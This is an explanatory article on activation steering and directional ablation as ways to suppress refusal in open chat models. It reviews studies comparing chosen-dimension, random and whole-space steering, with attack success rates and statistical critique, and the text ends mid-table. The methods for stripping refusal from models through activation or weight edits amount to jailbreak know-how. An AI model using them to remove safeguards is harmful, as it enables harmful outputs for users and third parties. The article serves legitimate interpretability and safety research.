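# Steering a chat model's activations to suppress refusal: chosen dimensions, random perturbation and whole-space steering compared

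## What is a steering vector, and how does it switch off a refusal?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to change what it writes. The prompt and the model's weights (the parameters set in training) stay the same. Researchers have used this technique, called activation steering, to change the topic, sentiment and toxicity of generated text. It can also weaken refusal (declining a harmful request) in a chat model trained for safety, if the person applying it has access to the activations.

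A steering vector has as many entries as the model's activations, usually thousands. An edit can use all of them, keep a chosen few and set the rest to zero, or replace the whole vector with random numbers. These edits give different results, which are evidence about how concentrated refusal is inside a model and how much else breaks when someone removes it.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

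A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of d numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The value of d is fixed for each model. For example, GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, has d = 1,600. In every layer, an attention component computes an update for each token using the tokens that came before, and a feed-forward network (often written MLP) then computes another update for each token separately. The model adds both updates to the token's list. After the last layer, it converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of these tokens becomes the next token of the answer. The process then repeats with the new token included.

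The list of d numbers for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, or activation, and each position in the list is a dimension. Steering works because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. Anything added from outside the model at one layer therefore carries through to later layers, which process it together with the model's own contributions.

A hidden state is also a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1, and it usually combines many dimensions. Much research on how language models work internally starts from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions, so that a hidden state far along a particular direction represents, for example, cheerful text or text about biology.

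A base model, which has only learned to predict text, does not refuse harmful requests, and it may answer a question with another question. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. The resulting refusals are formulaic. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found that all 300 refusals in a set of answers from the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni opened with "I'm", while none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". The first token of an answer therefore largely indicates whether the model will refuse. A few formatting tokens come between the user's request and the answer, marking the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Researchers usually look for refusal in the hidden states of these tokens, where the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything.

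### From two averages to an edit

The simplest steering vectors come from a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model continued a separate prompt. With this vector added, the model gave an affectionate ending to a sentence that opened with hatred. A vector built from "weddings", added at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90 per cent of its completions, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

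One pair of prompts carries a good deal of accident: the two words differ in more than sentiment. Averaging over many prompts removes most of that, and the result is the difference-in-means vector. For refusal, one runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the hidden state h at the same layer and token position each time, and computes

v = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests).

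The length of v is the distance between the two averages. Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector r, the direction along which the averages differ. This direction may not represent refusal alone, because it reflects any average difference between the two sets, and harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in subject matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts requests that the model refused with requests that it didn't.

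With v or r in hand there are two standard edits. Activation addition replaces each hidden state by

h′ = h + αv,

where the number α is the steering strength. Since v points from harmless to harmful, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it away, which is the convention that Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, spell out. Other papers build v so that it points towards whatever behaviour the experimenter wants, and there a positive α may suppress refusal. The scale varies as well. If v is the raw difference, α = −1 moves a hidden state back by one full gap between the averages; if v has length 1, the same α may be a tiny nudge. Values of α from different papers are not comparable until one has checked both points.

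Directional ablation has no strength to set. It removes from each hidden state its component along r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r.

The dot product h·r, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far h extends along r.

A toy example with four dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let r = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), which has length 1 because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and let h = (5, 2, 1, 3). The component of h along r is 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 5.2. Ablation subtracts 5.2 times r, which is (4.16, 3.12, 0, 0), and leaves (0.84, −1.12, 1, 3), whose component along r is zero. Only the first two entries change, because r is zero in the third and fourth.

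For this h, activation addition with v = r and α = −5.2 gives the same result, but the two edits differ on other inputs. Suppose a harmless request produces the hidden state (1, 0.5, 2, 1), whose component along r is only 1.1. Ablation removes that 1.1, leaving zero. Addition with α = −5.2 still subtracts 5.2, leaving −4.1, a value the model may never produce without steering. A fixed subtraction that suits harmful requests therefore overshoots on harmless ones, and it probably disturbs ordinary text more than ablation does.

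Zero may not be a natural value for the component either, so ablation can also distort the model's activations. If harmless requests in the toy model have an average component of 1.1, setting it to zero removes something present in ordinary text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that directional ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. The remedy is to remove the component and then add back the average for harmless requests. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) describes this corrected version as a generalisation of the two standard edits, with a baseline term that both lack.

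### The single-direction result

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal. They studied 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for every combination of layer and formatting token. They then chose one vector by testing the candidates on separate instructions. Ablating a good candidate had to reduce refusal of harmful instructions and leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged, while adding it had to increase refusal of harmless instructions. They excluded the layers nearest the output, where a vector might work merely by blocking the word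 "I".

Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen direction in two ways. First, they ablated it at every layer and every token while the models answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models refused nearly all of these instructions without the edit, and far fewer with it. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent. Second, they added the vector while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

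Adding the direction as well as ablating it gives much stronger evidence than ablation alone. Ablation could stop refusals by damaging the model in some general way, but general damage is very unlikely to explain why adding the direction makes the model decline a question about yoga in fluent prose. Arditi and colleagues also checked whether ablation only blocks the usual wording of a refusal. They asked the edited Llama 3 8B to repeat a stock refusal sentence, and it did.

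Ablating r at every layer is mathematically equivalent to permanently changing the weights so that no part of the model can write to the hidden states along r. Arditi and colleagues compared this weight edit with other attacks on the 159 standard requests in HarmBench, another public test set. The percentages below are the share of requests the model complied with, as judged by HarmBench's own classifier. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text.

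| Model | No edit, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt makes a very large difference for the Llama 2 models, and the edit works rather poorly on the two larger ones when the prompt is present. Llama 2 seems to be more responsive to system prompts in general, and its written instructions can partly restore a refusal that the edit has weakened. The explicit safety guidelines in the default Llama 2 prompt, which the Qwen prompt lacks, do not seem to explain the difference between the models by themselves. When Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 prompt to the edited Qwen 7B, the edit's success rate fell only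 from 79.2 to 75.5 per cent. Over twelve system prompts, the edited Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Someone who controls the model can leave the system prompt out, so the last column is arguably the relevant one for judging the risk.

The edited models kept most of their abilities. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, the average loss was below one percentage point, although Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on the mathematics test GSM8K. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models are trained to avoid, so it is a poor test of whether the edit changed anything besides refusal.

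Safety training appears to build on a direction the model already has. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models, measuring how closely hidden states aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. In the base models, too, alignment was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, though base models do not refuse. Most likely, pretraining already separates harmful text from harmless text, and safety training attaches refusal to that distinction. The name "refusal direction" is therefore somewhat doubtful. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the effect of editing the direction, and that the underlying concept could be harm or danger. They present their work, which covers open models from 2024 and earlier, as proof that such a direction exists rather than as a study of the best way to find it.

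The recipe remains useful, and researchers still apply it to newer models such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, but the claim that a single direction controls refusal needs qualifying. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, 2026). Wang, Miehling and colleagues confirmed that one direction controls safety refusals, but found that even five do not reliably control refusals of harmless requests that the model has been instructed to refuse (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, 2026).

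### Measuring success and damage

Edits are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge decides the model answered rather than refused. The score depends heavily on the judge. The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and any answer without one counts as a success. Siu and colleagues note that a search for the token "I" would flag an answer beginning "I can do that!" as a refusal, while a refusal in unusual words would count as a success. Arditi and colleagues found similar problems. When they asked an edited Llama 3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it politely corrected the premise, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. An edited Qwen 72B began another answer with a refusal phrase and then complied.

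Steering adds a worse problem, because a large enough edit can turn the output into gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases, so a broken model would score as a complete success on a phrase list. Classifiers that detect harmful content avoid much of this problem. Wang and colleagues go further and count an ablated answer as a success only if a judge model finds it both coherent and free of refusal. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used, and small differences between rates from different judges are not meaningful.

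Damage to the text needs a separate measure, usually perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a rise after steering is a sign that the edit has disturbed something.

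The losses that Arditi and colleagues measured on Llama 3 8B match the toy case. On harmless answers that the unedited model had written, the loss was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtracting the difference-in-means vector. These correspond to perplexities of about 1.22, 1.24 and 1.55. Both edits reduced the refusal score to 1 per cent, but ablation raised the loss on ordinary text far less. On a sample of scraped web text, the three perplexities were about 10.5, 10.6 and 11.8. Subtraction raised perplexity by about 28 per cent on the model's own answers and 13 per cent on the web text, so comparing perplexities is of little use unless they were measured on the same text.

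Papers also differ in which model's predictions they use. Arditi and colleagues measured how well the edited model predicts a fixed text. Turner and colleagues did the same for their wedding vector, but when they steered the sentiment of film reviews, they used a separate model, GPT-3, to score the steered output. The first method measures harm to the model's predictions, while the second measures how odd its writing has become, and the two scores can diverge.

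### Two meanings of "subspace" and two of "random"

Papers on steering use the word "subspace" for two different things. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, mean a subset of dimensions. They pick some of the d places in the hidden state and steer only there, with the formula

h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v).

Here m is a mask, a list of d zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, which keeps the entries of v where the mask is one and sets the rest to zero. The mask size is the number of ones.

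Wang and colleagues use "subspace" to mean the span of several directions, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling those directions and adding them together. A subspace's size is its rank, the number of independent directions in it. Each direction can have nonzero components in all d dimensions. Ablating the subspace removes the part of h that lies in it.

The toy case shows the difference between mask size and rank. A mask of size 1 that keeps only the first dimension turns r into (0.8, 0, 0, 0), and steering with it changes one entry of h. The span of r has rank 1, but ablating it changed two entries, and in a real model it would normally change nearly all of them. Suppose we add a second direction, s = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), at right angles to r. The component of h along s is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, and ablating both directions leaves (0.84, −1.12, −0.8, 0.6). This edit has rank 2 but changes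 all four dimensions, whereas a mask of size 2 could change only two. When Arditi and colleagues write that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal, they mean a subspace of rank 1, not a single entry of the hidden state. A finding that a few hundred masked dimensions are enough to suppress refusal would therefore neither confirm nor contradict their claim.

"Random" can also mean two different things. A random mask keeps randomly chosen dimensions of the refusal vector, so every remaining entry is still part of that vector. For a random direction, the experimenter draws all the entries by chance, as Joad and colleagues did for one of their controls, so any relation to refusal is a coincidence.

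A randomly masked refusal vector is typically much closer to the original than a random direction is, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a random mask keeps k of d dimensions, the surviving vector has on average k/d of the original squared length. Its cosine similarity with the original is typically about √(k/d) when the vector's weight is spread fairly evenly, or about 0.32 for a mask that keeps 160 of 1,600 dimensions. A random direction in the same space has a typical cosine similarity of 1/√1,600, or 0.025, and is as likely to point towards refusal as away from it. A randomly masked refusal vector is thus a weakened refusal vector, and it may well suppress refusal if the steering strength is high enough. If a random direction suppresses refusal, there must be a different explanation, since the edit contains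 almost nothing of the refusal vector. When a handful of dimensions hold most of the refusal vector's length, most small random masks will miss them, and the surviving piece will be much weaker than the average suggests.

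## What happens when only the critical dimensions are steered?

In a study that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Roh and colleagues tried three edits on the same harmful requests: steering in a few hundred selected dimensions, in every dimension, and in an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions. Steering in the selected dimensions gave the highest peak attack success rate (ASR), 92 per cent. Whole-space steering peaked at 84 per cent, and steering in random dimensions stayed below 60 per cent. The study gives fairly good evidence that the choice of dimensions matters, but much weaker evidence that steering in selected dimensions works better than steering in all of them.

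### Massive activations

The selection method starts from the fact that most entries in a language model's hidden states are small, but a very few are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values massive activations and loosely defined them as entries with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in the hidden states for a short sentence met this definition. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. These entries always appeared in the same two dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

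Massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long passages, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues set all four of the model's massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on ordinary text became infinite, and average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Performance barely changed when they set the same entries to their usual averages, or when they zeroed an equal number of median-sized entries instead. So the model cannot work without these values, although they act like constants and carry almost no information about the text.

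Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add these values to the hidden state, where they persist until a few late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. Researchers are still studying what triggers the early blocks; Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace it to a single entry in the input to one feed-forward network. The size of the largest values also seems to vary a good deal between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did find massive activations in Llama 3 8B, so the two studies may have treated the first token differently. Either way, a method that selects dimensions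 by size could work better in some models than in others.

Roh and colleagues argue that the dimensions with very large values also carry meaning. Their main model was the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. In biology prompts, dimension 2106 has its highest values on words such as "ATP" and "respiration", and 73 per cent of the tokens that activate it strongly are biological terms. In mathematics prompts, most of the tokens that activate it most strongly are general words. Dimension 334, which has the largest values of all, is high on "biology" in one set of prompts and on "mathematics" in the other.

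This does not really conflict with the finding that massive activations are constants. In all the biology and mathematics examples that Roh and colleagues print in full, dimension 334 has the value 2,043.9 on the first token, the marker that opens every prompt. Its values on later words are far smaller and vary. The same dimension can be constant on the first token and related to the topic elsewhere. Calling dimension 334 a "topic marker" is generous, though, because its values on "school" and "questions" are nearly as high as on "biology".

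### Choosing the dimensions

To find out which dimensions matter, Roh and colleagues first masked one dimension at a time and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On average, only 12 of the 2,304 dimensions lowered accuracy by 4 points or more when masked. The largest drop was 14.6 points, and the great majority of dimensions made little difference.

This direct test needs a separate run for every dimension, so they used a shortcut. They ran the model on sample prompts from a subject, ranked the dimensions by activation magnitude, and kept the top k. With k = 100, this recovered on average 89 per cent of the ten dimensions that mattered most in the direct test. The shortcut needs no training and no knowledge of what any dimension represents.

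However, only the first few selected dimensions are massive. On biology prompts, the top dimension had an average magnitude of 115, the tenth 11, the hundredth 1.9, the three-hundredth 1.35 and the five-hundredth 1.19, close to the average of 1.17 over all dimensions. If harmful requests produce a similar profile, a mask of several hundred dimensions contains a handful with very large magnitudes and hundreds with ordinary ones.

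A drop in accuracy also may not mean that a dimension represents the subject, because masking a dimension that holds a constant the model needs would cause a large drop in any subject. In Qwen 3 8B, masking the top-ranked dimension lowered accuracy by 38 points out of about 73, masking the second lowered it by 50, and masking the fifth lowered it by 0.2. This looks much more like the collapse that Sun and colleagues produced by zeroing massive activations than like a loss of schoolbook knowledge.

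Roh and colleagues ran a control that partly addresses this worry. They masked the tenth-ranked dimension for a different subject from the one being tested. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered performance by 1.8 points, compared with 3.4 when they masked the tested subject's own tenth-ranked dimension. So about half of the drop at that rank was specific to the subject.

### Steering through a mask

Applying a mask m changes the edit from h + αv to h + α(m ⊙ v), so the selected entries change by the same amount as in whole-space steering and the others stay the same.

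Take the toy hidden state h = (5, 2, 1, 3) and the direction r = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) again. Subtracting 5.2 times r brought the component of h along r from 5.2 to zero. With a mask that keeps only the first dimension, the steering vector becomes (0.8, 0, 0, 0). At the same strength, α = −5.2, the edit subtracts 4.16 from the first entry and gives

h′ = (0.84, 2, 1, 3).

The component along r is now 0.84 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.87. The masked edit removed 3.33 of the original 5.2, or 64 per cent, because the first entry accounts for 64 per cent of r's squared length.

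Raising the strength to α = −8.125 lowers the first entry to −1.5 and brings the component along r to zero. But this edit has length 6.5, compared with only 5.2 for the unmasked edit. In general, the shortest edit that moves a hidden state a given distance along r is one along r itself, and masking can only make it longer. If a masked vector suppresses refusal better than the full one, the reason must be how later layers use the individual dimensions, or harm done by the entries that the mask leaves out.

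### The jailbreak test

To attack refusal, Roh and colleagues used AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, each paired with a compliant target response. They built the edit from 260 requests and tested it on 50 others.

They built the steering vector from 100 of the 260 requests. They attached a phrase typical of either a compliant answer or a refusal to each request and averaged the hidden states over the phrase's tokens. The vector is the compliant average minus the refusing average, so a positive α pushes the model towards complying, unlike in the toy example. Both averages come from the same harmful requests, so differences in subject matter cancel out.

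The researchers computed the mask separately. They joined all 260 requests to their target responses, ran the model on the combined texts, and kept the dimensions with the largest activations. They tried mask sizes from 100 to 500 in steps of 100 and steering strengths from 0 to 13. The random masks had the same sizes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request and separately scored its coherence and fluency from 1 to 5, regardless of content. An answer counted as fulfilling the request only if it provided requested content, so gibberish should fail.

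| Edit | Dimensions changed | Peak ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 100 to 500 | below 60% |
| Whole-space steering | all | 84% |
| Critical dimensions, smallest mask | 100 | 84% |
| Critical dimensions, best mask | 300 or 500 | 92% |

The last row is uncertain because the paper gives two different sizes for the mask behind the 92 per cent result. The mask covers 13 per cent of the dimensions in the main text, which fits 300 of Gemma's 2,304, but 500 dimensions in the appendix, which would be 22 per cent. This matters little for the main claim, because the smallest mask, with about 4 per cent of the dimensions, already did as well as the whole vector.

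When only the critical dimensions were steered, the attack success rate rose quickly with steering strength and peaked at α = 10. With whole-space steering, the rate levelled off at a lower strength and then fell. Roh and colleagues suggest that editing every dimension adds noise, which makes the text incoherent before refusal is fully suppressed. Random masks reached only moderate rates, and needed higher strengths to do so.

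Roh and colleagues call the influence of random dimensions negligible, which seems too strong given that random masks reached a moderate success rate. A random mask of 300 dimensions keeps on average 13 per cent of the steering vector's squared length, so it should have some effect at high strength. Cheng and colleagues also found that a refusal vector in a different model kept most of its effect when up to about 40 per cent of its entries were dropped at random.

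The second set of curves plots ASR against text quality. All three edits lower quality as α rises, but they differ in how much compliance they produce at a given quality. Whole-space steering reached a high ASR at a quality of around 2.6. Steering only the critical dimensions gave a higher ASR at the same quality, and its ASR kept rising past the point where whole-space steering stopped gaining, with quality still above 2. Random masks lowered quality without a matching gain in ASR.

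A score a little above 2 out of 5 means the text is poor. Roh and colleagues give an example in which whole-space steering answered a request with repeated fragments, scored 1, while the masked edit answered it in fluent prose, scored 4. The average answer near the peak was evidently much worse than that fluent one, so someone who wanted usable answers would have to accept a success rate below 92 per cent.

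### Edits of unequal length

The three edits differ in size at the same strength, α. The masked formula multiplies the components left after masking by α, without rescaling them to the original vector's length. At α = 10, whole-space steering therefore always makes a larger edit than masked steering, and this alone could explain why whole-space steering starts to break the text at a lower strength.

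The same problem is more serious in the comparison with random masks. A random mask of 300 dimensions leaves a vector about 36 per cent as long as the original, since √0.13 is 0.36. The critical mask may well leave more. If it keeps 80 per cent of the squared length, it leaves a vector about 89 per cent as long as the original, and the curves against strength compare a large edit with a small one at each α. A random mask would then need α ≈ 25 to make an edit as long as the critical mask makes at α = 10, but the tested range ended at 13.

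It is hard to guess how much of the steering vector v the critical mask keeps, because Roh and colleagues ranked dimensions by the size of their activations, not by the size of their entries in v. Since v is a difference between two averages, a dimension with an enormous but constant value contributes nothing to it. But a small relative change in an enormous value is still large. In Llama 2 7B, the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141, hundreds of times that of a median entry.

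The curves that plot success against text quality are more informative here because they leave out steering strength. Random masks damaged the text but produced few successes for that amount of damage. If they had failed only because their edits were too short, they would have left the text almost intact. Edit length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between chosen and random dimensions, though it may explain part of it. Rescaling every masked vector to a common length could settle the question.

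### Fifty test requests

The 50 test requests were separate from the 260 used to build the vector and the mask, so the edit doesn't work only on the requests that shaped it. But both sets come from the same collection, so the test gives little evidence about harmful requests of a different style.

Fifty requests are also too few to separate 92 from 84 per cent, which correspond to 46 and 42 successes. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −5 to +21 points. Both methods were tested on the same requests, so a paired comparison can be more sensitive. But even in the case most favourable to the mask, where it succeeded on every request that whole-space steering did and on four more, a four-to-nil split in either direction would arise by chance one time in eight.

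The way Roh and colleagues chose the peaks adds to the doubt. They report each method's best result over all the settings tried, apparently on the same 50 requests. The best result for whole-space steering was picked from one curve, and the best for masked steering from five, one for each mask size. If five settings each had a true success rate of 84 per cent and independent errors, the best measured rate would average about 90 per cent. The errors here are not independent, because the settings share the same requests, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it could still account for a good part of an 8-point lead.

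Sampling error does not explain the gap between the critical dimensions and the random masks. A rate below 60 per cent means at most 29 successes out of 50, against 46 for the critical dimensions, a difference of more than four standard errors. The random masks' rate was also the best from five mask sizes, which favours them. It would help to know how much the outcome varies between random draws, since a mask that includes one of the few giant dimensions may behave quite differently from one that includes none.

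### What the mask selects

Roh and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of critical dimensions mediates refusal. The experiment shows that editing such a set is enough to suppress refusal. Showing that the set is also necessary would require steering all the other dimensions and finding that refusal survives. Without that test, steering the rest of the hidden state might also suppress refusal, and refusal might be present in many places.

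The selected dimensions may also have no special connection to harm or refusal. The ranking used only harmful requests with compliant answers and didn't compare them with refusals or harmless text, so a dimension that is large on every kind of text would also rank high. Many such dimensions exist. For example, eight of the ten leading dimensions that Roh and colleagues show for biology are also among the ten they show for mathematics.

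The obvious control would be a mask of the same size built from biology questions and applied to the same refusal vector. If it raised the ASR to about 90 per cent, the success would be due to large dimensions in general. If it performed like a random mask, the claim about dimensions specific to harmfulness would be much stronger. The MMLU experiment includes a similar control using other subjects' dimensions, but the jailbreak experiment compares critical dimensions only with random ones, most of which have small activations. The results therefore don't establish whether the critical dimensions work better because they are related to refusal or because their activations are large.

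### Other data and other models

The jailbreak result comes from one collection of requests and, it seems, one small model. Roh and colleagues also compared masked and whole-space steering for raising the model's accuracy on MMLU. With the mask size and strength tuned separately for each subject, masked steering improved accuracy by 3.1 points on average and whole-space steering by 1.5. Masked steering did better in 34 of the 57 subjects and worse in 5.

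Much of that advantage depends on tuning the mask size for each subject. With the size fixed at 500 for every subject, the average gain fell to 2.1 points, which removes about two-thirds of the lead over whole-space steering. At a fixed size of 100, the gain was 1.47 points, slightly below whole-space steering's 1.51. Masked steering had the same extra freedom to choose a size in the jailbreak comparison, so the MMLU figures are a reason to expect its lead there to shrink under a fixed size too.

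Results for individual MMLU subjects also change between models. In Gemma 2 2B, whole-space steering lowered the formal logic score by 8 points, and a tuned mask avoided the loss. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, whole-space steering lowered the score by 2 points and the mask lowered it by 8. Differences of this size in a single subject are evidently too unstable to explain. The 8-point lead in the jailbreak test is no larger, so it may be unstable too.

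*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers related evidence from two other models. It uses curvature analysis to split a steering vector into a "sharp" part and a remainder, then compares how well the remainder and the whole vector jailbreak the models, again with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Qwen2.5 7B complied fully or partially with 80 per cent of 50 harmful requests when steered with the remainder, compared with 68 per cent when steered with the whole vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent of 100 requests. Llama refused every request when steered with the sharp part alone.

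Neither gap is large for its sample, at about 1.4 and 1.0 standard errors. The cut also differs from masking because it removes directions that may have components in every dimension. This is not a replication of the masking result, but it points the same way and makes it a little more plausible that part of a steering vector is unhelpful or counterproductive. A direct replication would need several hundred requests from more than one source, settings fixed in advance, and masked vectors of equal length.

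## Why do chosen dimensions do more than random ones?

A mask built from chosen dimensions usually keeps far more of a steering vector's effect than a random mask of the same size. This would produce a large gap in attack success rate (ASR) even if no dimension had a special connection to refusal. Most published differences between chosen and random dimensions are about as large as this explanation predicts. The main exception is a test in which nine chosen dimensions out of a model's 3,072 worked nearly as well as the whole vector, while the vector's nine largest entries and nine random ones had very little effect.

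### The first-order effect of a mask

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let L be the logit of a token that begins an answer minus the logit of a token that begins a refusal. A higher L makes an answer more likely. L depends on the hidden state h at the steered layer, and if an edit changes each entry h_i by a small amount δ_i, then

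L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + Σ g_i δ_i.

Here g_i, the gradient, is the rate at which L rises as h_i rises. Masked steering changes only the kept entries, each by αv_i, so the change in L is approximately

ΔL ≈ α × (the sum of g_i v_i over the kept dimensions).

To first order, the edit weakens refusal when α is positive, because the vector v points towards answering, as it did in the jailbreak test by Roh and colleagues.

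The formula shows why an entry's size is an imperfect guide to its importance. Suppose v = (4, 2, 1, 1) and g = (0.1, 0.5, 1, −0.4). The products of their entries are 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 and −0.4, which sum to 2.0. A mask that keeps only the first dimension keeps 73 per cent of the vector's squared length but only 20 per cent of its effect. Keeping only the second and third dimensions preserves 23 per cent of the squared length and all of the effect, because the other two contributions cancel.

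A random mask of size k keeps each of the d dimensions with probability k/d, so on average it keeps k/d of the full effect. In the toy case, the effects of the six possible masks of size two range from 0 to 2.0 and average 1.0. With thousands of dimensions, the relative spread is normally much smaller, unless a few dimensions dominate the sum or large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

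A random mask that keeps 13 per cent of the dimensions needs about 7.7 times the strength (1/0.13) to match the whole vector's first-order effect. The masked vector is about 0.36 times as long as the original, so at that strength the edit is 2.8 times as long as the whole-space edit. In general, a random mask that keeps k of d dimensions needs an edit √(d/k) times as long. The extra length doesn't increase L, but it still changes the hidden state and can disturb the text.

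At α = 13, the highest strength that Roh and colleagues tried, a random mask with 13 per cent of the dimensions had about the same first-order effect as whole-space steering at α = 1.7. Even the largest random masks, with 500 dimensions, only matched whole-space steering at α = 2.8, so the low success rates of random masks are unsurprising.

For a given mask size, keeping the dimensions with the largest products g_i v_i gives the largest first-order effect. Roh and colleagues chose the critical mask without using g or v, so it can have a large first-order effect only if dimensions with large activations also tend to have large entries in v or large gradients.

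### Selecting dimensions by gradient

In a paper from April 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured the gradients directly. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B with difference-in-means vectors. For the two smaller models, they also trained two vectors by gradient descent. For L, they used the logit of the steered model's preferred token minus the logit of the unsteered model's preferred token, at each position in the answer where the two tokens differed.

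Steering at full strength moves the hidden state far enough that the gradient changes along the way. Cheng and colleagues therefore averaged each g_i over ten strengths between zero and full strength. With enough steps, multiplying these averages by the vector's entries and adding up the products gives the exact total change in L. This holds only for the whole vector, because a masked edit moves the hidden state along a different path. Even so, averaging makes the products a better guide than gradients from the unsteered model alone.

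They then set a growing share of the vector's entries to zero, choosing the entries in four ways: smallest gradient first, smallest product of gradient and entry first, smallest entry first, or at random. They don't describe rescaling the remaining entries. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the difference-in-means vectors on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, as scored by the safety classifier LlamaGuard 2. StrongREJECT is the fairest of their three test sets because the gradients came from prompts in the other two.

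| Model | Whole vector | Entries dropped | Smallest gradient | Smallest product | Smallest entry | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.0 | 53% | 84.3 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.0 | 84% | 83.1 | 82.7 | 74.4 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.0 | 95% | 64.5 | 74.1 | 29.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2 | 52% | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2 | 84% | 82.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 67.4 |
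| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2 | 96% | 82.7 | 83.1 | 75.7 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88.8 | 56% | 89.5 | 90.1 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88.8 | 88% | 86.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88.8 | 97% | 78.3 | 84.7 | 69.0 | 15.7 |

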